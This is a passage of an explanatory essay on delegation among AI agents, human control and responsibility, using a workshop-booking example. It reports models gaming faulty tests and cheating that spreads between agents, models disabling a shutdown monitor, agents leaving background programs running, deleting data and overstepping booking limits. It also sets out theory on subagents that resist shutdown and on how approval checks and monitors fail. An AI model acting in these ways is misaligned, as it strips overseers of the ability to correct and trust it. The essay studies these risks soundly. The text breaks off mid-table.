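The effect varied widely between models. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments used only programming problems with a faulty test, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, so they don't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

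Some evidence comes from outside such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a group of agents that used a message board, where unwanted behavior seems to have spread from one agent to another. It is unclear how strong this influence was, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may mostly have encouraged behavior that had already begun.

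### When delegation makes work easier to inspect

Dividing a task can also bring decisions into view. If the workshop agent does everything itself, the steps behind its choice of caterer may be scattered among hundreds of others, such as emails to hotels and searches for train times. A subagent's record covers only the catering, and a person can compare the written instruction at the start with the written result at the end. The missing allergy is easier to spot in a one-sentence instruction than in the middle of a long run.

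A subagent with a narrow task also needs fewer permissions. The catering subagent cannot spend the budget, so the organiser doesn't have to search its record for payments and can concentrate on the agent that holds the card.

Agents can bring each other's decisions to a person's attention. In one encouraging case that Shapira and colleagues describe, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and both posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that the request fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira asked their owner how cautious to be. If a single agent had handled the request and complied, the owner might never have heard about it.

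The strongest argument for delegation is that it allows independent checks. Suppose each of three reviewers misses one error in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same error only one time in a thousand. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) builds on this idea, using redundancy and agreement between agents to make a system more reliable than its parts. But if all three reviewers have the same blind spot, they may still miss one error in ten, and their agreement will make the result look safer than it is.

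Such blind spots are easy to create by accident. Shapira and colleagues describe two agents that received an email claiming that someone had hijacked their owner's chat account. Both rejected the claim after asking that account whether the email was true. They were right, but a hijacker would have given the same answer, so the second agent's agreement added almost no evidence. Discussion between agents can also remove a useful disagreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which one agent gave up a correct minority view after the others criticized it.

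Handing work to an agent with a separate context can filter out a bad influence as well as a useful constraint. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70 percent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent.

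Delegation makes work easier to inspect if the system keeps each subagent's record, links it to the instruction that started it, and gives the checking agent evidence that the first agent did not supply. For the workshop, the checking agent would ask the caterer directly about the price and the nuts, because it can't find what the subagent's summary left out by rereading that summary. Somebody also needs time to review the results. The caterer's own agent is harder for the organiser to check because its record belongs to the caterer, so the best available check is written confirmation from a person who works there.

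## What people need in order to stay in control

Suppose the organiser opens the catering subagent's record on Wednesday and sees that nobody told the subagent about the nut allergy. There is still time to change the menu. But if the organiser presses a stop button that halts only the workshop agent, the subagent may still confirm a menu with nuts in it.

Control over an agent therefore takes more than a stop button. A person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and intervene before the effect is irreversible. The intervention also has to reach every agent working on the task. All of this takes time, and the times have to satisfy an inequality:

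time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to reach every agent < time until the effect is irreversible

The time available to reverse an agent's bad decision starts running when the agent makes it, even if nobody notices until later. Suppose the workshop agent pays a deposit at six in the evening, and the hotel gives refunds for 24 hours. The organiser sees the payment at nine the next morning, spends an hour finding out what it was for, takes two hours to consult a colleague and needs another hour to get through to the hotel. The organiser reaches the hotel 19 hours after the payment, in time for a refund. If the hotel gave refunds for only 12 hours, the same organiser, with the same stop button, would see the payment too late to get the deposit back.

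The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so nobody could have stopped it halfway. When an action is that fast, people have to control it beforehand, by approving it or limiting what the agent can access.

Agents' actions are also getting harder to notice and understand. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Hand-offs also scatter an agent's decisions across several records.

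### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where a common proposal was to keep a person "in the loop". *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points out that this person may not be able to do anything useful, especially if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities. Researchers therefore began asking what makes human control meaningful.

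*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. It adapts them from a theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own.

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in its situation. If the facts or people's reasons changed in a way that mattered, the system's behavior would have to change too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

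The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. This understanding can come well before the action. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of an accident, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

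Neither condition requires anyone to approve each step or be nearby when the system acts. Meeting both conditions also does not guarantee a good result, because a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may still have meaningful control over it.

A tester could check tracking in the Lisbon case by running the system with two mailboxes that are identical except for the message about the nut allergy. If it orders the same menu both times, it does not track the reason that matters most. Delegation can change the result:

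| Condition | Workshop agent works alone | Workshop agent uses a catering subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | It can find the message and change the menu | The subagent orders the same menu either way, unless the workshop agent passes the message on |
| Tracing | The organiser knows that the agent can read the mailbox, and expects to answer for its bookings | The organiser expects to answer for the bookings, but may not know that the subagent cannot read the mailbox |

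Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one way the tracing condition can fail. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Each meets only half of the condition. Similarly, the developers of the workshop agent may know that subagents see only what the agent passes on, but expect users to check. The organiser may expect to take the blame but believe that every agent has read the mailbox.

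Training could close this gap by teaching organisers what subagents can see. Designers could also change the environment so that the difficult situation never arises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. For the workshop, a booking form could refuse any catering request that leaves the allergy field empty.

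The conditions leave people to agree on whose reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them, and an organiser, a hotel and a guest may disagree. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody can prevent bad outcomes, not only that somebody can be blamed for them. However, the tracing condition does not require that person to be able to act in time. An organiser who understands the agent perfectly but goes hiking without a phone meets the condition, even though they cannot get a deposit back by Thursday.

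### Why an agent may build subagents that do not stop

Even a timely intervention fails if part of the system ignores it. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend, took up this problem before agents like today's existed. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, even though most goals give it a reason to resist. A corrigible agent tolerates being switched off, does not deceive its programmers, and repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them. Any agents it creates must be corrigible too, so that people keep their ability to correct the system.

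In a simple model by Soares and colleagues, an agent takes an action, sees whether anyone has pressed its shutdown button, and then takes a second action. Its designers have one scoring rule, U<sub>N</sub>, for ordinary work and another, U<sub>S</sub>, for how well the agent shuts down.

The obvious design uses U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and U<sub>S</sub> if somebody does. But if shutting down scores too low, the agent has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down scores too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

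Utility indifference, a technique from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, tries to balance the two. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's score after a first action a is

- U<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button
- U<sub>S</sub> + f(a) if somebody does

The correction f(a) is the ordinary score the agent would expect without a shutdown, minus the shutdown score it would expect with one. Adding f(a) to U<sub>S</sub> replaces the expected shutdown score with the expected ordinary score. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not it is shut down, so it will not give up any score to change the chance of a shutdown.

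The same cancellation removes any incentive to build subagents that stop. Suppose the workshop agent can start a catering subagent with or without a working connection to the stop button, and that setting up the connection costs it one point of ordinary work. With invented scores, the calculation is:

| First action | Expected U<sub>N</sub> | Expected U<sub>S</sub> | f(a) | Total if nobody presses | Total if somebody presses |
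|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent with the connection | 99 | 50 | 49 | 99 | 99 |
| Subagent without it | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the connection to gain one point. Scoring the failed shutdown at −1,000 instead of 0 would not change this, because f(a) would rise to 1,100 and the total would still be 100. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds however small the gain and however bad the shutdown. In their example, an agent that writes the software for a construction site's heavy machinery would accept no inconvenience to make the machines stop safely.

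This is because the agent, before it sees the button, acts as if nobody will ever press it. Similarly, someone sure they would never need to brake would not pay for brakes. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but Soares and colleagues find that it still makes an agent act on false beliefs, for instance by taking bad gambles.

Telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behavior above everything else would not work well either, since it might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Soares and colleagues leave open how much an agent should be willing to give up to preserve that behavior.

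The later paper *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) finds that another version of utility indifference also fails to preserve shutdown in subagents. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt can guarantee good results from indifference only by assuming, among other things, that people can still shut down any subagents. Otherwise the agent does not prepare for a shutdown instruction and may build subagents that resist one.

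### Proposals for agents that create agents

One approach relies on an agent's tendency to preserve its own goal. If its reward function includes shutting down on request, an agent that protects this function will also try to pass it on to its successors. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a suitably designed agent would meet the requirements of Soares and colleagues in this way, provided that several conditions hold and its builders also take some physical design measures.

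Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single score with five separate values, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's decision.
2. Keep the off-switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

The agent still adds these up, but Nayebi sets the weights far enough apart that doing the task better cannot make up for violating a safety value. Nayebi also defines creating a subagent so that the new agent always inherits the same five values. The workshop agent would then have no choice to make about the stop connection, because every subagent would have a reason to preserve it.

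Nayebi proves an upper bound on the probability of a safety failure that holds even if the agent has learned the values imperfectly. But the bound grows with the length of the task. If the agent values each round of action at 90 percent of the one before, one of the bound's factors rises from about 17 for 10 rounds to about 1,700 for 50. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short tasks and very accurate training.

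Inheritance also fails if someone tampers with a subagent. Nayebi shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate the safety values. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if a given computer program eventually finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether such an agent would misbehave could also tell whether any program finishes, which is known to be impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an auditor could certify a subagent for its next thousand actions.

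*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes how an agent with a single goal scores its options. The agent can refuse any update to its goal, including a shutdown, without penalty. An action's new score is its expected value under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. Working to avoid a shutdown therefore no longer raises the agent's score, and accepting one always scores slightly higher than refusing it.

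To extend this to subagents, Hudson adds a penalty, larger than any possible gain on the task, for creating any agent that does not accept updates or pass the same property on. In the example above, creating the subagent without the stop connection would lose more than it gained, so the agent would choose the one that scores 99.

Hudson tested the basic method on three language models by describing the changed goal in their instructions and giving them a chance to disable a monitor that could have them shut down. The share that disabled it fell from 73 percent under the original goal to 1 percent under the changed one. The experiment did not involve subagents, and the theory for subagents assumes that designers already know which actions create agents that resist updates. Hudson suggests that training a neural network on such a goal should count as one of these actions, but does not offer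 a complete definition.

Some work on shutdown leaves out the preservation and repair of safety measures. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), for example, requires only that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. This narrower scope may make the problem easier to solve, but an organiser with six subagents also needs safety measures to be preserved and repaired.

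These results concern agents that maximise a precisely stated score, and a language model fits that description only roughly at best. They do not show that the workshop agent wants to leave out the stop connection. For today's agents, a more immediate question is whether the surrounding software can find everything an agent has started. Ash, one of the agents Shapira and colleagues studied, left two background programs running with no end condition, and stopping the model's loop does not necessarily stop programs like these.

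### Narrowing authority and taking it back

If the bank and the mail server refuse an agent's requests once its authority has ended, an organiser depends less on the agent's willingness to stop. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft by Bucci and Lu for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends giving each delegate only as much authority as its purpose requires, and keeping the limits visible and enforceable as the authority moves between systems.

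For the workshop, the authority might shrink like this:

| Holder | What it may do | When the authority ends |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop agent | Book and pay for the event up to 20,000 euros, with approval for deposits | Friday evening |
| Catering subagent | Request quotes of up to 3,000 euros, but pay nothing | Thursday at noon |
| Menu subagent | Email one named caterer about the menu | Wednesday evening |

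Each holder of delegated authority can do only part of what the holder above it can do, but their combined spending can still exceed the original limit. If an agent with 4,000 euros lets two subagents spend up to 3,000 euros each, together they can spend 6,000 euros. To prevent this, the payment system has to count every purchase against one shared limit.

The systems must also record which agent's authority came from which. If the organiser cancels the workshop, withdrawing the workshop agent's authority should also withdraw the catering subagent's, and then the menu subagent's. Bucci and Lu warn against checking authority only when a session begins, because a subagent could then keep acting on authority the organiser has since withdrawn. A mail server that checks authority before sending each email would stop the subagent at its next message.

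If the server cannot check, perhaps because of a network outage, Bucci and Lu want it to refuse. This is safer but less convenient, since a short outage could stop all the agents. An expiry date adds protection by ending a subagent's authority even if the organiser has forgotten the subagent exists.

Revocation cannot reach everything, and an action may already be under way when it arrives. Bucci and Lu call this race unavoidable and recommend deciding in advance whether such actions may finish and how to record them. Suppose the organiser revokes all authority at noon:

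| Work under way at noon | Effect of the revocation | What is left to do |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent is about to request a quote | The mail server refuses to send it | Nothing |
| The bank received a payment a second earlier | The payment may go through | Record it and ask for a refund |
| A caterer has accepted an order | None, because the agreement already exists | Negotiate a cancellation |
| The caterer's own agent is planning the menu | None, because it acts for the caterer | Tell the caterer |

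Stopping everything at once is not always the safest choice. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown command while constructing a building. Letting go of the machinery immediately could endanger people nearby, while taking the building apart could keep parts of the agent running for days. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might follow an instruction to clean up in ways its designers didn't intend.

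The workshop agent could cause a milder version of this problem if it stopped after inviting 40 people but before telling them that the event is off. The organiser could allow for this by reducing the agent's authority instead of removing it. For example, the agent could keep permission to send cancellations and read replies for one hour, but not to make payments or start subagents. A person would have to finish anything that took longer.

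### How much one person can oversee

Managers use the term "span of control" for the number of people one supervisor can oversee effectively. A rough calculation gives a similar limit for agents. If each agent raises r decisions an hour and a person needs m minutes to review each one properly, that person can oversee at most 60 / (r × m) agents. At four decisions an hour and three minutes each, the limit is five agents, and the person has no time for anything else. If each of the five agents then starts three subagents that raise decisions at the same rate, there are 20 agents and four hours of reviewing to do every hour.

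An orchestrator can reduce the load on the person overseeing it by answering its subagents' questions itself, but then nobody reviews those answers. People can also spend less time on each decision, and there is good evidence that they do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the coding agent's requests for permission. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests are probably harmless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

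The testers also became less careful over time. They refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This decline is known as approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than they would about their own files, but this does not explain the decline.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage goes beyond tired eyes. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument runs roughly as follows:

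1. To oversee an agent reliably, a person needs attention, a grasp of the current situation and skill in the work itself.
2. A person who leaves the work to an agent practises it less and follows it less closely.
3. The person therefore becomes worse at judging the agent's work, and is least prepared for the rare failures where human judgement matters most.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues think it is worse with AI agents because the user has to pursue a task and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read.

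They support the argument by reviewing other people's studies. In one, experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In another, people who wrote essays with the help of language models showed less connectivity between brain regions.

The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. In Anthropic's experiment, people's attention declined within a session, and a break might restore it. Losing skill would be more serious because people would need practice to regain it. But taking shortcuts does not prove that someone has lost the skill, and writing an essay is different from supervising an agent. A study that followed the same overseers for a year or more and regularly tested them without their agents would be more convincing.

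Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favor models that produce confident, simplified summaries, which would make careful review even harder. They present this as a risk they have not measured.

Some of their remedies are meant to keep people thinking during the work. For instance, the organiser could write down a preferred hotel before seeing the agent's choice, or review related bookings together instead of approving them one by one. Others are meant to preserve skill and attention over time, through breaks, task rotation and regular work without AI. An organisation can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers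 could misuse the results to judge performance.

They expect some readers to reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise a step in a plan already in progress. This is a real difference, but it does not rule out adaptation. Users may learn which requests deserve attention, and designers may learn to build agents that make fewer requests.

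### The dispute over required approvals

In response to approval fatigue, Anthropic argued in its February study of agent autonomy that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, but do not need to approve every action. In August it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

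In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, this check blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89.0 percent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that the check let through, so also requiring a person's approval would have raised the share of blocked commands to just 89.6 percent.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have had riskier work.

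The software writer Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make agents safe. But Willison points out that the check still misses 11 percent of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it protects against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

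Other researchers and officials want to keep required approvals but use them selectively. They think an organisation should define in advance when a person must decide, based on an action's risk, its sensitivity and whether anyone can reverse it. The organisation could relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. Several of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies also aim to save experts' limited attention for decisions that need it.

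The two positions overlap, since hardly anyone defends requiring approval for every action, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to systems in use. They differ mainly in who decides which actions need review, and when. With a defined decision point, the agent must stop before a non-refundable payment whether or not anything looks wrong. If people only need to be able to intervene, the agent continues unless a person or an automated check notices a problem.

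Anthropic's figures offer some support for asking people to make fewer, larger decisions. Its users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, but only 3 percent of its requests to take a single action. Users may reject plans more often because plans contain more to disagree with. But the 39 percent rate suggests that many users read them, so approval may work better for a plan than for each command that carries it out.

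The decision points can change during a task. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, argue that both sides can have reasons to adjust an agent's autonomy. The organiser may demand more approvals after losing trust in the agent, and the agent may ask for more guidance when it has less confidence in itself or its circumstances. They also allow for an agent extending its own autonomy, which is harder to accept when money is at stake. A payment system that enforces the organiser's limit would prevent the agent from exceeding it, while still letting the agent ask for more freedom.

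The better approach also depends on whether anyone is available. An organiser who is watching can interrupt a bad booking, so requiring approval adds little beyond a guaranteed pause. The organiser who is hiking can't intervene until Sunday. Requiring approval would protect the deposit, but it would leave the workshop without a hotel on Friday unless a colleague had the authority to answer.

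## Who is responsible for what an agent decided

Suppose the organiser tells the workshop agent to ask before committing the company to anything non-refundable. The agent passes the venue search to a subagent that a booking firm runs on its own computers, but doesn't pass on this rule. On Wednesday, the subagent accepts a hotel's non-refundable 6,000-euro contract online in the company's name. The organiser never sees the contract. On Thursday, the company postpones the workshop, and the hotel keeps the money.

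### Causing, being to blame and having to answer

People who ask who is responsible for this loss may want to know who caused it, who is to blame, or who has to answer for it.

A common test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By this test the loss has many causes, including the organiser's request, the hotel's terms, the subagent's decision and the company's change of plan. Most of them involve no wrongdoing.

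A person is to blame only if they did something wrong and have no good excuse. Answering for an outcome means explaining it and bearing its consequences, and a person may have to do this even if they are not to blame. If a new cook burns a guest's dinner, the restaurant's manager apologises and takes the meal off the bill, even if the manager trained the cook well. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (Königs, 2022) similarly separates blame from a moral duty to compensate someone for damage.

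*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken. Culpability is blame for wrongdoing. Moral accountability is a person's duty to explain their actions to others, and public accountability is the same duty for officials toward the public. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. AI can weaken one of these without affecting the others. For example, a doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to the patient, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame.

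### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that AI can leave nobody responsible is Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It starts from how people usually divide responsibility for machines. An operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results by starting it. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

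No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings while in use. A mathematical proof that waiting times will eventually reach their minimum would not rule out errors along the way.

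The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough knowledge of the circumstances and enough control over what happened.
2. For some actions of a learning system, no person had enough of either.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those actions.

Matthias focuses on the people involved and does not argue for the third premise. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007, defended that premise by arguing that punishing a machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

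The workshop agent differs from the lift in that its model does not change during the week. But Matthias observes that software agents act outside their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may hear of a fault too late to do anything about it. This applies to the subagent and its contract.

### Where the argument can fail

The premise about knowledge and control may be too strict, because people often lack both. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) reviews experiments suggesting that hunger, hidden biases and other influences affect people's choices without their noticing, and that people often give mistaken reasons for what they did. Researchers dispute how reliable some of these findings are. We hold each other responsible despite these limits, and Vallor and Vierkant think we can justify doing so if it helps people become more responsible over time.

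Vallor and Vierkant add that holding someone responsible works only if blame can affect them. Blame does not affect software, and the people behind the software may never have to face those it harmed. Vallor and Vierkant call this a vulnerability gap. Their account removes one reason for thinking that nobody is responsible, but it still requires a person who is in a position to respond to blame.

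People can also take on roles that make them answerable for things they do not control. Dog owners answer for bites they could not predict, and an organiser who agrees to run a workshop accepts a similar duty for its bookings. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility for what an AI system did. Vallor and Vierkant object that this does not explain why it matters who takes it. If a junior employee volunteered to take the blame for a fatal accident, few victims would be satisfied.

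A more direct objection to the claim that nobody had enough control is that someone chose to use an unpredictable system. The organiser could not have predicted this particular contract, but anyone who lets agents sign contracts can foresee that they will sometimes sign bad ones. Königs gives the example of an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to anticipate the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is clearly to blame.

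Königs concludes that a responsibility gap can arise only if nobody was careless or malicious. Anyone who believes in such gaps must then describe behavior that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one, and Königs thinks nobody has done so.

People can reduce errors that they cannot individually predict. Qu and colleagues and Anthropic found that written limits and well-timed reminders can make agents overstep less often. Champagne argues in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) that nobody can foresee and limit what a truly autonomous machine does, because its decisions have no causal link to those of its makers. This argument depends on a kind of autonomy close to free will, which the workshop agent does not have.

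Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more practical difficulty. To call someone careless, we need a standard of reasonable care. Engineers have such standards for bridges, but people still disagree about how far similar ones can be set for AI. Until there is some agreement about how much testing and supervision is enough, a developer may sincerely believe it has done its part.

A few philosophers suggest that the system itself could sometimes be responsible. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Christian List has proposed treating some AI systems like group agents and giving them a form of moral and legal responsibility. Companies are group agents, and people hold them responsible although they have no feelings of their own. However, a company has money to compensate its victims, and its managers can change how it works. The subagent has no money or managers,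 and it may no longer exist after returning its summary. Vallor and Vierkant also point out that today's systems lack capacities that responsible agents need, such as moral awareness and understanding. The booking firm can correct its subagent, but this is more like repairing a machine than blaming a person.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices* summarises the reasoning in two cases. If we can trace responsibility to people, there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target either, then it is a mistake to demand that someone be held responsible, so there is still no gap. Tigard also recommends forward-looking measures, such as demanding that a system do better in future.

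Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some losses. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay, society bears the loss. Tigard's view extends this attitude to learning machines. *Mele's Digital Zygote* objects that fixing a faulty network afterwards does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly warn that people who can easily excuse themselves have less reason to prevent harm, and that victims may go without compensation.

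Königs answers that careless people can never use the excuse, so they still have a reason to take care. In practice, this depends on whether anyone can show that they were careless, which is difficult if the evidence was in a subagent's record that the system has deleted.

### Many people with a little control each

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before machines could learn, and Königs treats it as separate from the responsibility gap.

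Lost control and divided control are easy to confuse because both can end with nobody accepting blame. Goetze's *Mind the Gap*, for example, uses "responsibility gap" broadly and traces it partly to the dilution of agency in large design teams. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the people involved could have prevented the outcome if they had shared what they knew and used all their powers. If they still could not have prevented it, they had lost control of the system. If they could have prevented it easily, they had enough control between them, but each had only a part.

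By this test, delegation chains mainly create a problem of many hands. Each hand-off can bring in another organisation that chose some settings, wrote some instructions or supplied a tool. None of them sees the whole task, and each can truthfully say that others made the result possible. The organisations can solve much of this by cooperating better, for instance by agreeing on who checks what and passing on warnings about known faults. Cooperation would not help with an error that nobody could have prevented even with all the information.

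### Blame that falls on the nearest person

When many people share control, blame may land on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control takes the blame, and this protects the reputation of the technology. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of an Air France airliner in 2009.

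EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers who work in industry, notes that blame for an agent's decision can shift to a person accidentally or intentionally. For example, a company could add an approval button mainly so that the customer who pressed it can be blamed when something goes wrong.

A brief from George Mason University (2026) finds the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. The safety driver was supposed to step in but, according to the brief, could not do so in practice. However, federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Someone in a moral crumple zone may therefore deserve part of the blame, though not the share that belongs to the people who designed the system.

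### Who could have prevented the contract

In the Lisbon case, suppose the deployer is the company's IT department, which made the workshop agent available to staff. The developer is the firm that built the agent, and the subagent's operator is the booking firm. Suppose also that they knew the following:

| Party | What it knew | What it did not know | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
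| Organiser | The agent could start subagents | The agent might not pass on the rule about refunds | Asked for a daily list of new commitments |
| Deployer | Outside subagents could accept contracts in the company's name | What this organiser had asked for | Required a person's signature on contracts |
| Developer | In tests, the agent sometimes dropped conditions when it delegated | Anything about this workshop | Attached the original instructions to every hand-off, or warned customers |
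| Subagent's operator | Its subagent accepts non-refundable terms unless told not to | The organiser's rule | Made the subagent ask before accepting such terms |

Matthias's argument doesn't apply here, because its premise that nobody had enough knowledge or control is false. All four contributed to the loss, and none of them could have predicted this contract. But three of them knew about a specific weakness that made a contract like this likely sooner or later, and each of the three could have fixed it.

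On Königs's approach, we would next look for carelessness. The developer has the weakest excuse, because it knew its agent dropped conditions and neither fixed the fault nor told customers. The operator could have guessed that most customers would want to be told about a 6,000-euro commitment they cannot cancel. The IT department left in place a power it knew about. The organiser gave a sensible instruction and had no reason to expect the agent to lose it, so the organiser bears little or no blame. Tigard would also want all of them to improve their systems, whoever was at fault.

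This is mainly a case of many hands, since any one of the changes in the table would probably have prevented the loss. Each party can point to another that could have acted, but that is a poor excuse for ignoring a fault it knew about. As with the nut allergy, the tracing condition for meaningful human control fails because the party that knew about the agent's weakness was not the one that expected to answer for the result.

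The organiser is also the person most likely to become the crumple zone, because the company's finance department will see the organiser's name on the booking. The department can fairly ask the organiser to explain what happened and help recover the money, but it would be unfair to treat the organiser as the person who made the mistake. That judgement would change if the organiser had written "just get it booked, I don't need to know how", since such vague instructions can be a way to avoid knowing.

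For there to be a true responsibility gap, the facts would have to be different. Suppose the developer had attached the rule to every hand-off, the operator's subagent always asked before accepting non-refundable terms, and the IT department had tested the two systems together. After reading thousands of similar contracts correctly, the subagent misreads an unusual clause and classifies the contract as refundable. The people involved would not have expected this error even if they had shared what they knew. Nobody seems to be at fault, as might also be true if a careful employee had misread the clause. Someone still has to bear the loss, and the company and the booking firm could agree in advance on how to divide it.

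### How people assign causes and blame

Philosophers' verdicts on such cases may differ from those of other people. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with about 690 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. In most of the experiments, participants read a fictional story in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a conversation with a user. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party.

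In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown had only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had chosen the method. On average, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and Brown at 42. The second experiment divided about 160 people among three versions of the story, which gave the AI different amounts of freedom:

| Version of the story | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
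|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown sets the goal and the means | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
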